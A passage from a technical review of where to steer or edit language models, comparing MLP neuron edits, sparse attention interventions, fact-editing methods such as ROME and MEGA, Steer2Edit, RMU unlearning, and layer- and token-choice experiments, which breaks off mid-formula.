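In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) changed only one of the roughly 295,000 MLP neurons in Qwen3.5-4B. They wanted a chat character who is sometimes warm and sometimes distant. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, ran the model on all 16 replies, and ranked the neurons by the difference in average activation between the two kinds of reply, scaled by how strongly each neuron writes to the residual stream. After testing the top candidates, they chose neuron 7515 in layer 9.

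At every position in the prompt and the reply, they added this amount to the neuron's activation:

$$\Delta a = d\,\frac{m_L}{\lVert w^{\text{out}} \rVert}$$

The number $m_L$ is the median length of the residual stream after layer $L$ on a reference passage, and $w^{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output direction. Dividing by the length of $w^{\text{out}}$ makes doses comparable between neurons. If $m_L$ is 20 and $w^{\text{out}}$ has length 0.5, a dose $d$ of 0.3 adds 12 to the activation. This adds a vector of length 6 to the residual stream, which is 30% of $m_L$.

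This scaling makes random neurons a fair control, because the same dose adds a vector of the same length. Three language models rated replies to nine messages from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (distant), without information about which edit had produced each reply.

| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random layer-9 neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
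| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

The chosen neuron had a clearly larger effect than any of the random ones, but the random neurons also made the replies somewhat more distant, so part of the effect probably comes from any disturbance to the model. Each average covers just 27 replies, and in a blind comparison, a human reviewer judged the replies in many pairs to be about equally distant.

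Chawla and Dhiman also reversed the sign of the dose between messages in a conversation. The character's tone moved in the planned direction on 18 to 21 of 24 switches, depending on the rater, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron. With the negative dose, replies were about as warm as with no edit (1.55 against 1.56 for rater A). The unedited character was already close to the warm end of the scale, so these conversations mainly show that the edit can make the character more distant.

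The edit lowered coherence from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, and the character sometimes refused to do simple arithmetic, with replies such as "Who cares about math". At a dose of 0.5, replies became vaguer without becoming more distant. The study also tried four published recipes for steering with one neuron, and none produced the intended character. The study doesn't compare neuron 7515 with an ordinary steering vector or with a prompt that asks for a guarded character, so it shows that one neuron can be enough, but not that using one is a good choice.

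### What a neuron edit adds to the stream

Adding a constant $\Delta a$ to one neuron's activation adds the fixed vector $\Delta a\, w^{\text{out}}$ to the MLP output at every position. Chawla and Dhiman's edit is therefore a steering vector along the neuron's output direction, $w^{\text{out}}$. Although the edit changes only one activation in the MLP at each position, it can change every component of the residual stream. Adding the same vector directly to the residual stream after layer 9 would have the same effect, so the experiment is better evidence that the direction is useful than that the MLP is a good place to edit.

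The language and personality edits are different. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two signals, and both Tang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues define a neuron's activation as only the first of them. If an edit raises that signal by $\Delta$, the neuron's contribution changes by

$$\Delta\,\left(x \cdot w_k^{\text{gate}}\right) w_k^{\text{out}}$$

where $x \cdot w_k^{\text{gate}}$ is the second signal. This product depends on the token and can even be negative. The same edit can therefore push one way at one word and the opposite way at another, which no fixed steering vector can do, whether someone adds it to the attention output or to the MLP output. This flexibility is a real difference between the sites, although the experiments don't show how much it contributed.

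### From one position to a whole text

An MLP neuron receives input from only one position, but editing it at every position lets it influence a whole text. With a prompt of 100 tokens and a reply of 50, Chawla and Dhiman's edit acts at about 150 positions. Attention heads in later layers can also carry the edit's effect to later positions, as can the guarded sentences the model has already written.

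The reversals of tone separate these effects a little. When the dose changed sign after a distant message, the model usually became warmer, even though the conversation still contained the distant text. The current edit therefore often influenced tone more than the earlier replies did. But the new dose applied to earlier positions as well as new ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change came from the edit at each new token or from vectors that attention copied forward.

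The edit to the German neuron does not have to be repeated, because the neuron fires again wherever the model detects German. A neuron can keep responding to a property of the text even though it stores nothing between positions.

### Sparse edits inside attention heads

The success of small sets of neurons might seem to be an advantage of MLPs. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, got similar results from attention. Their "neurons" are individual numbers in the attention heads' inner vectors, before $W_O^h$, so they are not MLP neurons. The method, called DSI, chooses a small set of these coordinates across all layers and heads:

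1. It measures how much each coordinate changes, on average, between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none.
2. It multiplies that change by a gradient, modified to be less erratic, which estimates the effect on the correct answer's score.
3. It starts with the $n$ coordinates that have the largest estimated effects.
4. It repeatedly adjusts which coordinates are in the set and how strongly to change each one, while keeping the number at $n$ or below.

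The last step matters because edits interact. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, both equal to 1. Adding 1 to either raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to both raises it by 3. Summing estimates made for one coordinate at a time would predict a gain of only 2.

Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list of words. They compared it with function vectors, which are dense steering vectors built from the average outputs of selected heads. The table gives the average accuracy on prompts without examples, first for tasks where the answer is not in the prompt and then for tasks where it is.

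| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B, answer not in prompt | Qwen3 8B, answer not in prompt | Llama 3.2 3B, answer in prompt | Qwen3 8B, answer in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 28% | 3% |
| Function vector, best layer | 57% | 33% | 63% | 43% |
| 64 coordinates, no repeated adjustment | 66% | 53% | 73% | 65% |
| 64 coordinates, full DSI | 89% | 87% | 98% | 98% |

Sixty-four coordinates are less than 0.1% of those available in each model. They came from many heads, mostly in the middle and later layers. Spreading them across layers helped when the set was small, but with 64 or more, coordinates from a single layer could also work well.

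DSI optimises its edit for the correct answers on each task, while function vectors come from averages. This gives DSI an advantage besides sparsity, so the table doesn't show that sparse edits are better than dense ones in general. DSI's edits are also sparse only inside the sublayer and, as with neuron 7515, can still change the whole residual stream.

These 12 tasks are scored only on the first predicted token, so they show that attention activations can control single-token behaviours very well, contrary to the first half of the rule. Ernst and colleagues also steered whole responses towards hundreds of concepts in Gemma 2, editing at every token except the first. DSI performed about as well as recent dense methods with a few thousand coordinates, and matched some older ones with only 64. In the 9B model, 81 coordinates appeared in more than 80% of the successful edits to text concepts,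 so some of them probably support steering in general rather than any one concept.

### Whether attention supplies the signal

A defender of the rule could reply that language and personality neurons only respond to a signal that attention has brought to them. This is very plausible for personality, because Deng and colleagues found the personality neurons while the model was following a description in its prompt, and only attention can carry information from that description to the words of the reply.

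The reply is only partly right for language, because a single token is often enough to identify the language. The many language neurons in LLaMA-2's second layer may rely on such tokens. Attention matters more at tokens that several languages share, such as commas and numbers.

There is also direct evidence that attention heads supply language signals in some layers. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) traced language features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B and found that one head in layer 29 contributed strongly to them. Features in some other layers seemed to come from earlier layers.

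*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) set 16 such language heads to zero in models that process both images and text. The models then answered German and French questions in English, which never happened when random heads were zeroed instead. Answers to Chinese questions stayed in Chinese, so another part of the model must also carry the language. The language was also detectable at the token a few layers in, before any of the 16 heads had acted.

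Where the reply is right, it explains why a neuron normally fires, and this matters more for some edits than for others. Switching a neuron off has an effect only if the neuron is already active, so that edit depends on the signal from attention. An edit that switches a neuron on supplies the signal artificially, which is how Tang and colleagues could get a Chinese answer to a Spanish question even though the prompt contained no Chinese for an attention head to detect.

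## Editing weights: single facts and whole subjects

Raising a neuron's activation changes a model only while the edit is running, whereas changing the weights makes the effect last. The best-known methods change MLP weights, both to replace single facts and to remove whole subjects. This fits the rule of thumb for single facts, because the answer is often one token, but seems to contradict it for whole subjects.

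### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find where a model carries a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token, usually in several neighbouring layers at once, and measures how much of the probability comes back:

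$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, activation restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

On average, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject had large effects in the early and middle layers. Meng and colleagues based an editing method on this result, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value is the MLP output that $W$ produces from it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied ROME to a different kind of network, describes the procedure in three steps:

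1. Record the key $k_*$ for the subject.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the MLP output.
3. Add a rank-one matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ so that $(W + \Delta)\,k_* \approx v_*$.

The simplest matrix that does this is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{\lVert k_* \rVert^2}$$

The edit changes each neuron's output direction in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires on the subject. The formula also shows why an edit can affect other subjects. If $k_*$ is (2, 1), a subject with the key (1, 1) receives 60% of the change, while one with the key (−1, 2) receives none. ROME limits these side effects using statistics on other subjects' keys, gathered from a large body of text.

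Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and that success on paraphrases peaked at the 18th layer. They took this to confirm that the MLPs there store facts. When they edited late attention weights instead, the model could repeat the new statement but failed to generalise from it.

Hase and colleagues point out that attention and MLP layers can both show large tracing effects. The reason to prefer MLP weights came from the editing experiments, not from tracing.

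### Why finding a fact doesn't tell you where to edit it

If an edit works best where the fact is stored, tracing each fact should predict which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, already knew. They edited each fact at nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raised the probability from 0.01 to 0.90 would score about 0.90.

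ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6, its usual layer in GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6 the correlation between tracing effect and editing score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those last two figures are less dramatic than they look. ROME worked almost perfectly in every layer but the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly that layer's failure, and there was little other variation for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also held for scores on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and in a second model, GPT2-XL. Hase and colleagues then tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing explained at most another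 3.2% of the variance. It did best on a rather artificial goal, making the model give the right answer when its input was as noisy as in the tracing.

They suggest this happens because the residual stream gathers information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could hold a fact, even if only some of them do.

This weakens any argument for editing something at a site because it was found there. Causal tracing shows where information is during a normal run, while an editor needs to know where a change will have the desired effect. Likewise, a pets feature in an attention output is a reason to try steering there, but only testing edits at several sites can show whether steering elsewhere would be worse.

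Localisation can still be useful. Tracing identified the last token of the subject, which turned out to be a good position to edit, and in Generative Causal Mediation, heads chosen by patching steered responses better than randomly chosen heads. Hase and colleagues tested only MLP layers, so their experiment shows that tracing is a poor guide to which MLP layer to edit, but not whether editing attention weights would have worked better.

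### Adding attention weights to a fact edit

*PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) came closer to that comparison. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, search for a new full output for the layer and then change the MLP weights to produce it. PMET instead optimises one change to the attention output and another to the MLP output, both at the subject's last token. It then discards the attention change and updates only the MLP weights.

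Li and colleagues left the attention weights alone because of their study of 1,209 factual statements in GPT-J. After layer 15, the MLP outputs settled in a fairly stable direction, while the attention outputs kept changing. The team concluded that attention holds general patterns for extracting knowledge, which a new fact shouldn't alter. This evidence is indirect, because attention outputs could keep changing for other reasons.

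Their ablation is more useful. They applied up to 10,000 edits to GPT-J, changing either the MLP weights alone or both the MLP and attention output weights. Generalisation measures success on paraphrases, and specificity measures how well the model preserves facts that the edits shouldn't affect.

| Number of edits | Generalisation, MLP only → both | Specificity, MLP only → both |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96.1 → 96.8 | 80.1 → 78.9 |
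| 5,623 | 94.5 → 96.0 | 74.2 → 70.8 |
| 10,000 | 92.8 → 93.5 | 71.4 → 68.6 |

Updating the attention weights too made the edits generalise slightly better but damaged other facts more. This gives some support to the first half of the rule, but updating two matrices is a larger edit than updating one, and Li and colleagues didn't try updating the attention weights alone.

The optimisation in PMET's first stage can't show which sublayer should supply the new fact either, because in a parallel model such as GPT-J, any split of the total change between attention and the MLP gives the same output.

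### Where an edited fact appears

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, start from the criticism by Hase and colleagues. Instead of tracing a fact before the edit, they look at what has changed inside the model after the edit succeeds. For each attention or MLP output $c$, they measure how much adding it to the residual stream $h$ raises the log-probability of an answer $y$:

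$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

They calculated this in GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B at the last token of the prompt, before and after editing, for both the old and new answers. The editing methods were ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one MLP, and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights.

With all four methods, attention outputs in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the promotion of the new answer. The MLPs contributed almost nothing to it in GPT2-XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B. Attention and MLP outputs together suppressed the old answer, mainly in the middle layers.

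The weights that store an edit and the activations that promote its answer can belong to different kinds of sublayer. The three methods that change weights had changed only MLPs, but ROME and MEMIT write the new fact at the last token of the subject, and attention has to carry it from there to the end of the prompt. Cao and colleagues measured contributions only at the end of the prompt, where the fact arrives.

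Cao and colleagues use this result in their own method, MEGA, which changes facts without changing weights. MEGA records activations at the last token for prompts that lead to the old answer and prompts that lead to the new one, then learns a linear map from the first group to the second. While the model runs, MEGA applies the map over a range of layers whenever a detector flags the prompt as being about the edited fact. They tested MEGA at four sites, on 120 edits.

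| Site steered | GPT2-XL, layers 15–40: original prompt | GPT2-XL: paraphrases | LLaMA2-7B, layers 13–31: original prompt | LLaMA2-7B: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 98.3% | 79.2% | 94.2% | 82.5% |
| Residual stream after attention | 99.2% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 91.3% |
| Full residual stream | 98.3% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 77.9% |
| MLP output | 3.3% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

This seems to contradict the first half of the rule. Changing a fact is close to a single-token behaviour, but here attention edits succeeded almost every time while MLP edits almost always failed.

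The gap is surprisingly large, since an editor can in principle add the same vector to either output. The likely explanation is that the learned maps differ. At the end of the prompt, attention outputs differ a lot between the old and new answers, so a map fitted to them makes a useful change. The MLP outputs there may differ too little, or in the wrong way. Cao and colleagues don't report matching the size of the edits between sites, so the table is better evidence of where the difference between answers can be detected than of where an edit could introduce it.

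Attention edits also needed the right depth and more than one layer. In GPT2-XL, edits in layers 0–25 succeeded on only 18.3% of prompts, and edits in layers 31–47 on 22.5%. Steering the attention output of layer 30 alone worked on 0.8%, compared with 63.3% for steering the residual stream just after it.

MEGA was much more reliable than weight editing with ROME at preserving the new answer when the prompt cast doubt on it. But on a second dataset, about well-known people and things, MEGA produced the new answer 80% of the time in GPT2-XL, compared with 96% for ROME.

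### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

The lasting edits so far have concerned single facts. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same editing rule to both attention heads and MLP neurons to change three broader behaviours.

They begin with difference-in-means vectors, one for each attention output and one for each MLP output. Each head or neuron, numbered $i$, has a matrix $W_i$ that turns its inner activation $h$ into the vector $W_i h$ that it adds to the residual stream. (For a neuron, $h$ is a single number and $W_i$ is its output direction.) If $v_i$ is the steering vector for the same layer and sublayer, the edit is

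$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}\left(\frac{W_i^{\top} v_i}{\lVert W_i^{\top} v_i \rVert}\right)^{\!\top}$$

The first fraction makes sure that the edit changes the output only along the steering vector. The second determines which inputs trigger the edit, and it favours those on which the component already writes strongly along that direction. The strength $\lambda_i$ depends on how well the component's average output aligns with the vector:

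$$\lambda_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{g_i}{|g_i|}\cdot\dfrac{|g_i| - t}{\rho - t} & \text{if } |g_i| > t \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $g_i$ is the cosine similarity between $v_i$ and the component's average output, and a component is edited only if this alignment exceeds $t = \rho\alpha$ in magnitude. Together, $\rho$ and $\alpha$ control the overall size of the edit and how many components it leaves unchanged. For example, with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, a head with an alignment of 0.6 gets a strength of 2, one with −0.5 gets −1, and one with 0.3 is not edited.

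For a neuron whose average activation is positive, the formula amounts to tilting the neuron's output direction towards the steering vector. The neuron still fires on the same inputs, unless edits in earlier layers have changed what it receives.

Sun and colleagues chose separate values of $\rho$ for heads and neurons by trying a range on held-out data. The depth given for the truthfulness edits comes from the *Steer2Edit* project page. The best edits were divided between heads and neurons as follows.

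| Behaviour | Models | Edits to attention heads | Edits to MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B | A few heads, mostly in later layers | Close to zero |
| Preferring true answers | Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3-8B | A few heads, in early and late layers | Minor, and none in Gemma |
| Reasoning more briefly | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | Minor, and none in Qwen | Many neurons, across many layers |

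The edits raised LLaMA-2-7B's refusal rate under two attacks designed to bypass its safety training from 49.9% to 88.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on three unrelated tests from 35.5% to 28.0%. After editing, LLaMA-3-8B preferred the true answer 53.1% of the time, up from 40.3%. The edits also shortened Qwen's reasoning on a set of mathematics problems from about 6,700 tokens to about 4,000.

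Sun and colleagues also edited heads alone and neurons alone. For refusal, editing heads alone worked nearly as well as the best combined edit, while editing neurons alone brought less improvement and often damaged other abilities sooner. Heads also worked better for truthfulness. Neurons worked better for changing the length of reasoning, where editing heads alone made little difference.

The rule of thumb holds for refusal but not for the length of reasoning. Length is a very broad behaviour, since no single token shows it, yet MLP neurons controlled it best. Truthfulness is harder to classify because the test compares the probabilities of true and false answers instead of grading free text. The breadth of a behaviour therefore doesn't predict how the edits divide between MLP and attention.

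The position of the relevant information may be a better explanation, at least in part. A refusal depends on a request earlier in the text, which attention has to bring forward. Whether a model continues a long chain of reasoning may depend largely on its current step, though this is a guess. It's less clear how truthfulness would fit this explanation.

Sun and colleagues go further and conclude that different components encode these behaviours. Hase and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because an edit can work at a site where the model doesn't normally produce the behaviour. Sun and colleagues also compared two methods that change activations on the same refusal task in LLaMA-2-7B, and this comparison makes the division between components look less clear too. The methods were inference-time intervention and AUSteer, which scales individual units inside a sublayer.

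| Edit | Refusal rate | Accuracy on unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| Inference-time intervention, 96 heads | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer, 100 MLP units | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, 2,000 attention units | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit, mainly heads | 88.2% | 28.0% |

Changing 100 MLP units beat changing 96 heads on both measures. This shows that an MLP edit can produce a good deal of refusal, even though Steer2Edit got little from neurons. But the two methods select and edit their units differently, so the comparison doesn't establish that the MLP is the better site for refusal.

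A method that edits a single MLP did much worse. Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues designed in 2024 to change facts without disturbing others, but it raised the refusal rate only from 49.9% to 50.3%. They attribute this to editing only one layer and to the method's strict protection of other behaviour. A method that works for a single fact may be too narrow to change a disposition, whichever sublayer it edits.

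### Removing a subject with MLP weights

Unlearning aims to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge that would help someone to make a biological weapon. A common method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. It fine-tunes the model on two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sets out, the training minimises

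$$\lVert h_{\text{forget}} - c\,u \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert h_{\text{retain}} - h^{0}_{\text{retain}} \rVert^2$$

$h$ is an activation at one chosen layer, $h^0$ is its value in the original model, and $u$ is a random direction. The first term pushes activations on the forget set towards a meaningless vector of length $c$. The second term keeps activations on the retain set near their original values, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

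*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU can lower scores on WMDP-Bio, a test of 1,273 questions about hazardous biology, without greatly lowering scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Later versions mostly change the target of the first term. Adaptive RMU, described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), makes $c$ proportional to the length of the original activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features alike and proposes disturbing them more selectively.

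The choice of weights has received less discussion. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which develops two methods related to RMU, takes $h$ from the MLP output of layer 7 and updates only the MLP output matrices of layers 5, 6 and 7. It follows earlier work in updating only these matrices and gives memory efficiency as the reason. That is a sensible engineering choice, but it doesn't show that MLP weights work better than attention weights. To show that, someone would have to train the attention output matrices of the same layers with the same loss, and compare how much each edited model forgets when their other abilities have declined equally.

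RMU shows that editing MLP weights is enough to suppress a subject. In the first edited layer, changing the output matrix alters what the neurons write but not when they fire. Training can therefore make the model treat biology differently from other text only if those neurons already respond differently to it, which fits the earlier evidence that many MLP neurons fire on topics. Attention presumably supplies much of the information about the topic, since a word such as "culture" doesn't identify the subject on its own.

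RMU's test scores are poor evidence about how MLP edits affect whole responses, because the rule of thumb concerns the granularity of the output. WMDP-Bio covers many facts, and the model answers each of its multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The edit affects a broad range of prompts, but the behaviour being scored is as small as choosing between "a" and "an".

### Forgetting pets and talking about pets

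Removing knowledge of a subject and making a model talk about it are different tasks, and success at one says little about the other.

To make a model forget what it knows about pets, an edit should act only when the text is already about pets. Almost any disturbance that spoils the answers will do, so a random direction can work. The model might still write about dogs afterward, but vaguely or wrongly. Making a model bring up pets requires an edit that acts on unrelated prompts, such as ones about tax or the weather. This edit needs a particular direction, because a random one would only degrade the text. The model doesn't have to learn anything new about pets, only mention them more often.

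Making a model forget a subject therefore requires a site where it can already tell that subject apart from others, while making it talk about pets requires a site from which a pets vector can reach the words of the reply. The algebra suggests that such a vector has nearly the same routes to the reply from either sublayer of a layer. An editor could make the vector permanent by adding it as a constant to either sublayer's output.

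The methods may separate the two tasks less firmly. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the forget set as containing either knowledge or behaviour, and according to the subtitle of *Beyond Forgetting*, misdirection "elicits controllable side behaviors and capabilities". The formula makes this plausible, because if the random $u$ is replaced with a meaningful direction, the first term trains the weights to produce a steering vector whenever the forget text appears. Training on ordinary prompts instead of the forget text could then make the model talk about pets, by changing the same MLP matrices that RMU changes to make it forget.

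## Experiments that vary the layer or the tokens steered

Attention edits and MLP edits often differ in more than the sublayer, such as in the layer or the tokens they act on, and either difference could be mistaken for an advantage of one sublayer. Experiments that edit one kind of site and vary only the layer or the tokens give an idea of how large these effects can be.

### Steering a topic without choosing a sublayer

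In an early experiment on topics, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (*Activation Addition*, 2023) made GPT-2 XL write about weddings by editing the residual stream. They ran the model on the word "weddings" and on a blank space, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They added the difference to the input of one layer while the model continued the sentence "I went up to my friend and said". At layer 6 of 48, over 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without the edit. The method, called ActAdd, worked even at the first layer and became less effective after layer 6.

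One related word in 40 tokens was enough to count as a success, so the 90% is a generous measure of staying on topic. In a second test, on existing text, the vector lowered the model's perplexity by about 12% on text about weddings and hardly changed it on other text. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered perplexity about as much on wedding text but raised it by 13% on other text, so the vector does more than insert a word.

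Adding a fixed vector to a layer's input is equivalent to adding it to the previous layer's MLP output. Turner and colleagues describe their experiment as an edit to the residual stream, but it is therefore also a successful topic edit at an MLP output.

Adding the vector only at the start of the prompt still made the topic appear in words the model wrote later, so attention heads must have carried the effect forward. Starting the edit at a later position made the effect stronger, but changing the last position reliably broke the syntax.

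Turner and colleagues also varied the layer a vector came from while always adding it at layer 20. The difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm" made completions angry when taken from layer 20. It had an intermediate effect when taken from layer 2, and at most a very small one when taken from the embeddings. The early vectors may have had less effect partly because the residual stream has a much smaller norm in the first layers, and the evidence is a handful of completions. Still, it suggests that changing the layer in an experiment often changes the vector as well as the place of the edit.

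### A vector trained for each layer

*Activation Addition* computed its vectors from pairs of prompts, whereas *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained its own by reinforcement learning. The model attempted mathematics problems, and training adjusted the vector to make correct answers more likely while the model's weights stayed fixed. The researchers trained one vector for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, numbered 0 to 27, and tested each vector on six sets of problems.

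Without steering, the model solved 14.3% of the problems when it sampled its answers. A vector in layer 16 raised this to 40.0%, one in layer 24 to 24.6% and one in layer 27, the last layer, to about 30%. Steering all the layers together gave 42.9%.

The last-layer vector can change only the scores for the next token, so the researchers multiplied it by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. "To" had the highest cosine similarity, at 0.37, and the second-highest was 0.16. The probability of "To" increased most at the first generated token. The researchers then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt instead.

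| Edit | Accuracy, always taking the likeliest token | Accuracy, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 14.3% |
| "To" after the prompt | 35.5% | 25.5% |
| Last-layer vector | 38.7% | 29.4% |

One fixed token at the start of the answer recovers about three quarters of the gain, even though correctness depends on the whole answer and the vector acts at every token of it. A whole-response score can therefore improve largely because one token changed. The result is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the last-layer vector favoured "Step" and raised accuracy only from 11.7% to 14.7% with sampling.

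A vector in the next-to-last layer, layer 26, still has to pass through one more attention sublayer and MLP. In Qwen it reached 37.5%. When the researchers let the vector bypass the last attention sublayer and join the stream just before the MLP, it kept over half of its gain. Sending it through one of the value projections, which determine what a head copies, restored the rest of the gain. Sending it through any single query or key projection, which help set where a head attends, had little effect. The vector therefore works mainly by changing what the heads copy, by acting through the last MLP, and by changing the token scores directly.

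A new vector trained just before the last MLP reached 38.8%, about the same as the layer-26 vector. So moving an existing vector past the attention sublayer removed part of its gain, but training one for the new site largely avoided this loss. Results were similar in Llama, where the moved vector kept about 70% of its gain and the two trained vectors reached accuracies of 19.9% and 20.0%. Testing a vector at a site it wasn't trained for may therefore make that site look worse than it is.

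### One layer apart

Layers 23 and 24 of Qwen did much worse than their neighbours. To find out why, the researchers trained separate vectors at five successive points between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25.

| Where the vector enters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MLP output, layer 24 | 21.1% |
| Attention input after normalisation, layer 25 | 35.2% |
| Attention output, layer 25 | 36.2% |
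| MLP input after normalisation, layer 25 | 37.2% |
| MLP output, layer 25 | 38.2% |

At layer 25, editing the MLP output scores two points higher than editing the attention output. Moving the MLP edit back to layer 24 lowers its score by 17 points. Comparing the attention output of layer 25 with the MLP output of layer 24 would therefore show a 15-point advantage for attention, mainly because of the difference in layer.

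The researchers attribute the 17-point difference to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. A vector added to layer 24's MLP output can affect the rest of the network in every way that one added to layer 25's attention output can, but it also passes through layer 25's attention sublayer, which begins with that step. This extra route seems either to do harm or to make a good vector harder to train. The location is unusual, so being one layer off doesn't typically make such a large difference, but an experimenter who picks a single layer can't know in advance whether it is unusual.

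Combining layers can improve results slightly or make them much worse. The vectors for layers 14 and 25 gave 39.9% and 38.8% separately and 43.1% together, as good as steering every layer. The vectors for layers 22 and 23 gave 36.5% and 23.2% separately but only 13.8% together. The researchers had trained each vector alone, so neighbouring vectors were not adapted to each other. Steering vectors extracted separately from several layers have the same problem.

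### Switching the language at each depth

For a behaviour that is easier to score than reasoning, Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, mapped every layer of two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. At each layer he looked for the principal component (a direction along which activations vary a lot) that best separated two languages. He then edited the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d$$

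Here $d$ is a unit vector giving the direction, and $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages along it. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the languages at that layer, for example between English and Chinese.

| Switch | Layers that worked, Qwen (24 layers) | Layers that worked, Llama (16 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 17–23 | 4–6 and 11–16 |
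| English to Spanish | 5–7 and 17–21 | 4–10 and 14–16 |

In Qwen, steering the residual stream at layer 12 hardly worked for switching from English to Chinese, but layer 12 was one of the best layers for switching from Spanish to English. Someone who tested only layer 12 could have concluded that the residual stream controls language well or hardly at all, depending on the language pair.

Srivastav also tested random vectors of the same length as the language direction, a control that many site comparisons lack. At layer 18 of Qwen, with $\alpha$ at 5, the language direction made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, while random vectors made 2.7% Chinese. In Llama's late layers, random vectors also shifted the language somewhat, so some of the language direction's effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

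Editing the final layer of each model switched the language very easily but tended to produce repetitive text. In Qwen, a weak edit there ($\alpha$ of 0.5) gave 98% Chinese with little repetition, so the repetition seems to be caused mainly by too strong an edit. A strength that suits the middle layers can be far too high for the final layer, so a comparison that used one strength for all layers would penalise whichever site was late.

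Removing the language direction gave a different pattern across layers from adding it. With Chinese prompts, Qwen's replies were normally 89% Chinese, and they stayed that way when Srivastav removed the direction in an early or middle layer. Removing it in the last layer cut the figure to 17.6%, and the model mostly replied in English instead. He concludes that the model selects its output language in late layers. Another possibility is that later layers write the signal again after an early removal, which can't happen after the last layer.

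### Steering only some of the tokens

The experiments on depth mostly left the choice of tokens alone. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, did the reverse, keeping the direction $v$, the layer and the strength $\alpha$ fixed while varying which generated tokens to steer:

$$h_t' = h_t + m_t\,\alpha\,v, \qquad m_t \in \{0, 1\}$$

The switch $m_t$ is 1 for a steered token and 0 for any other. Each method had the same budget, a fixed share of tokens that it could steer. One method chose tokens at random and others chose those where the model was uncertain about the next token. A method called CFP chose tokens whose activations pointed least towards the desired behaviour. CLABS, the most elaborate, also takes recent tokens into account. It steers token $t$ with probability

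$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p\, e_t + \kappa_i\, \bar e_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta\, e_t$$

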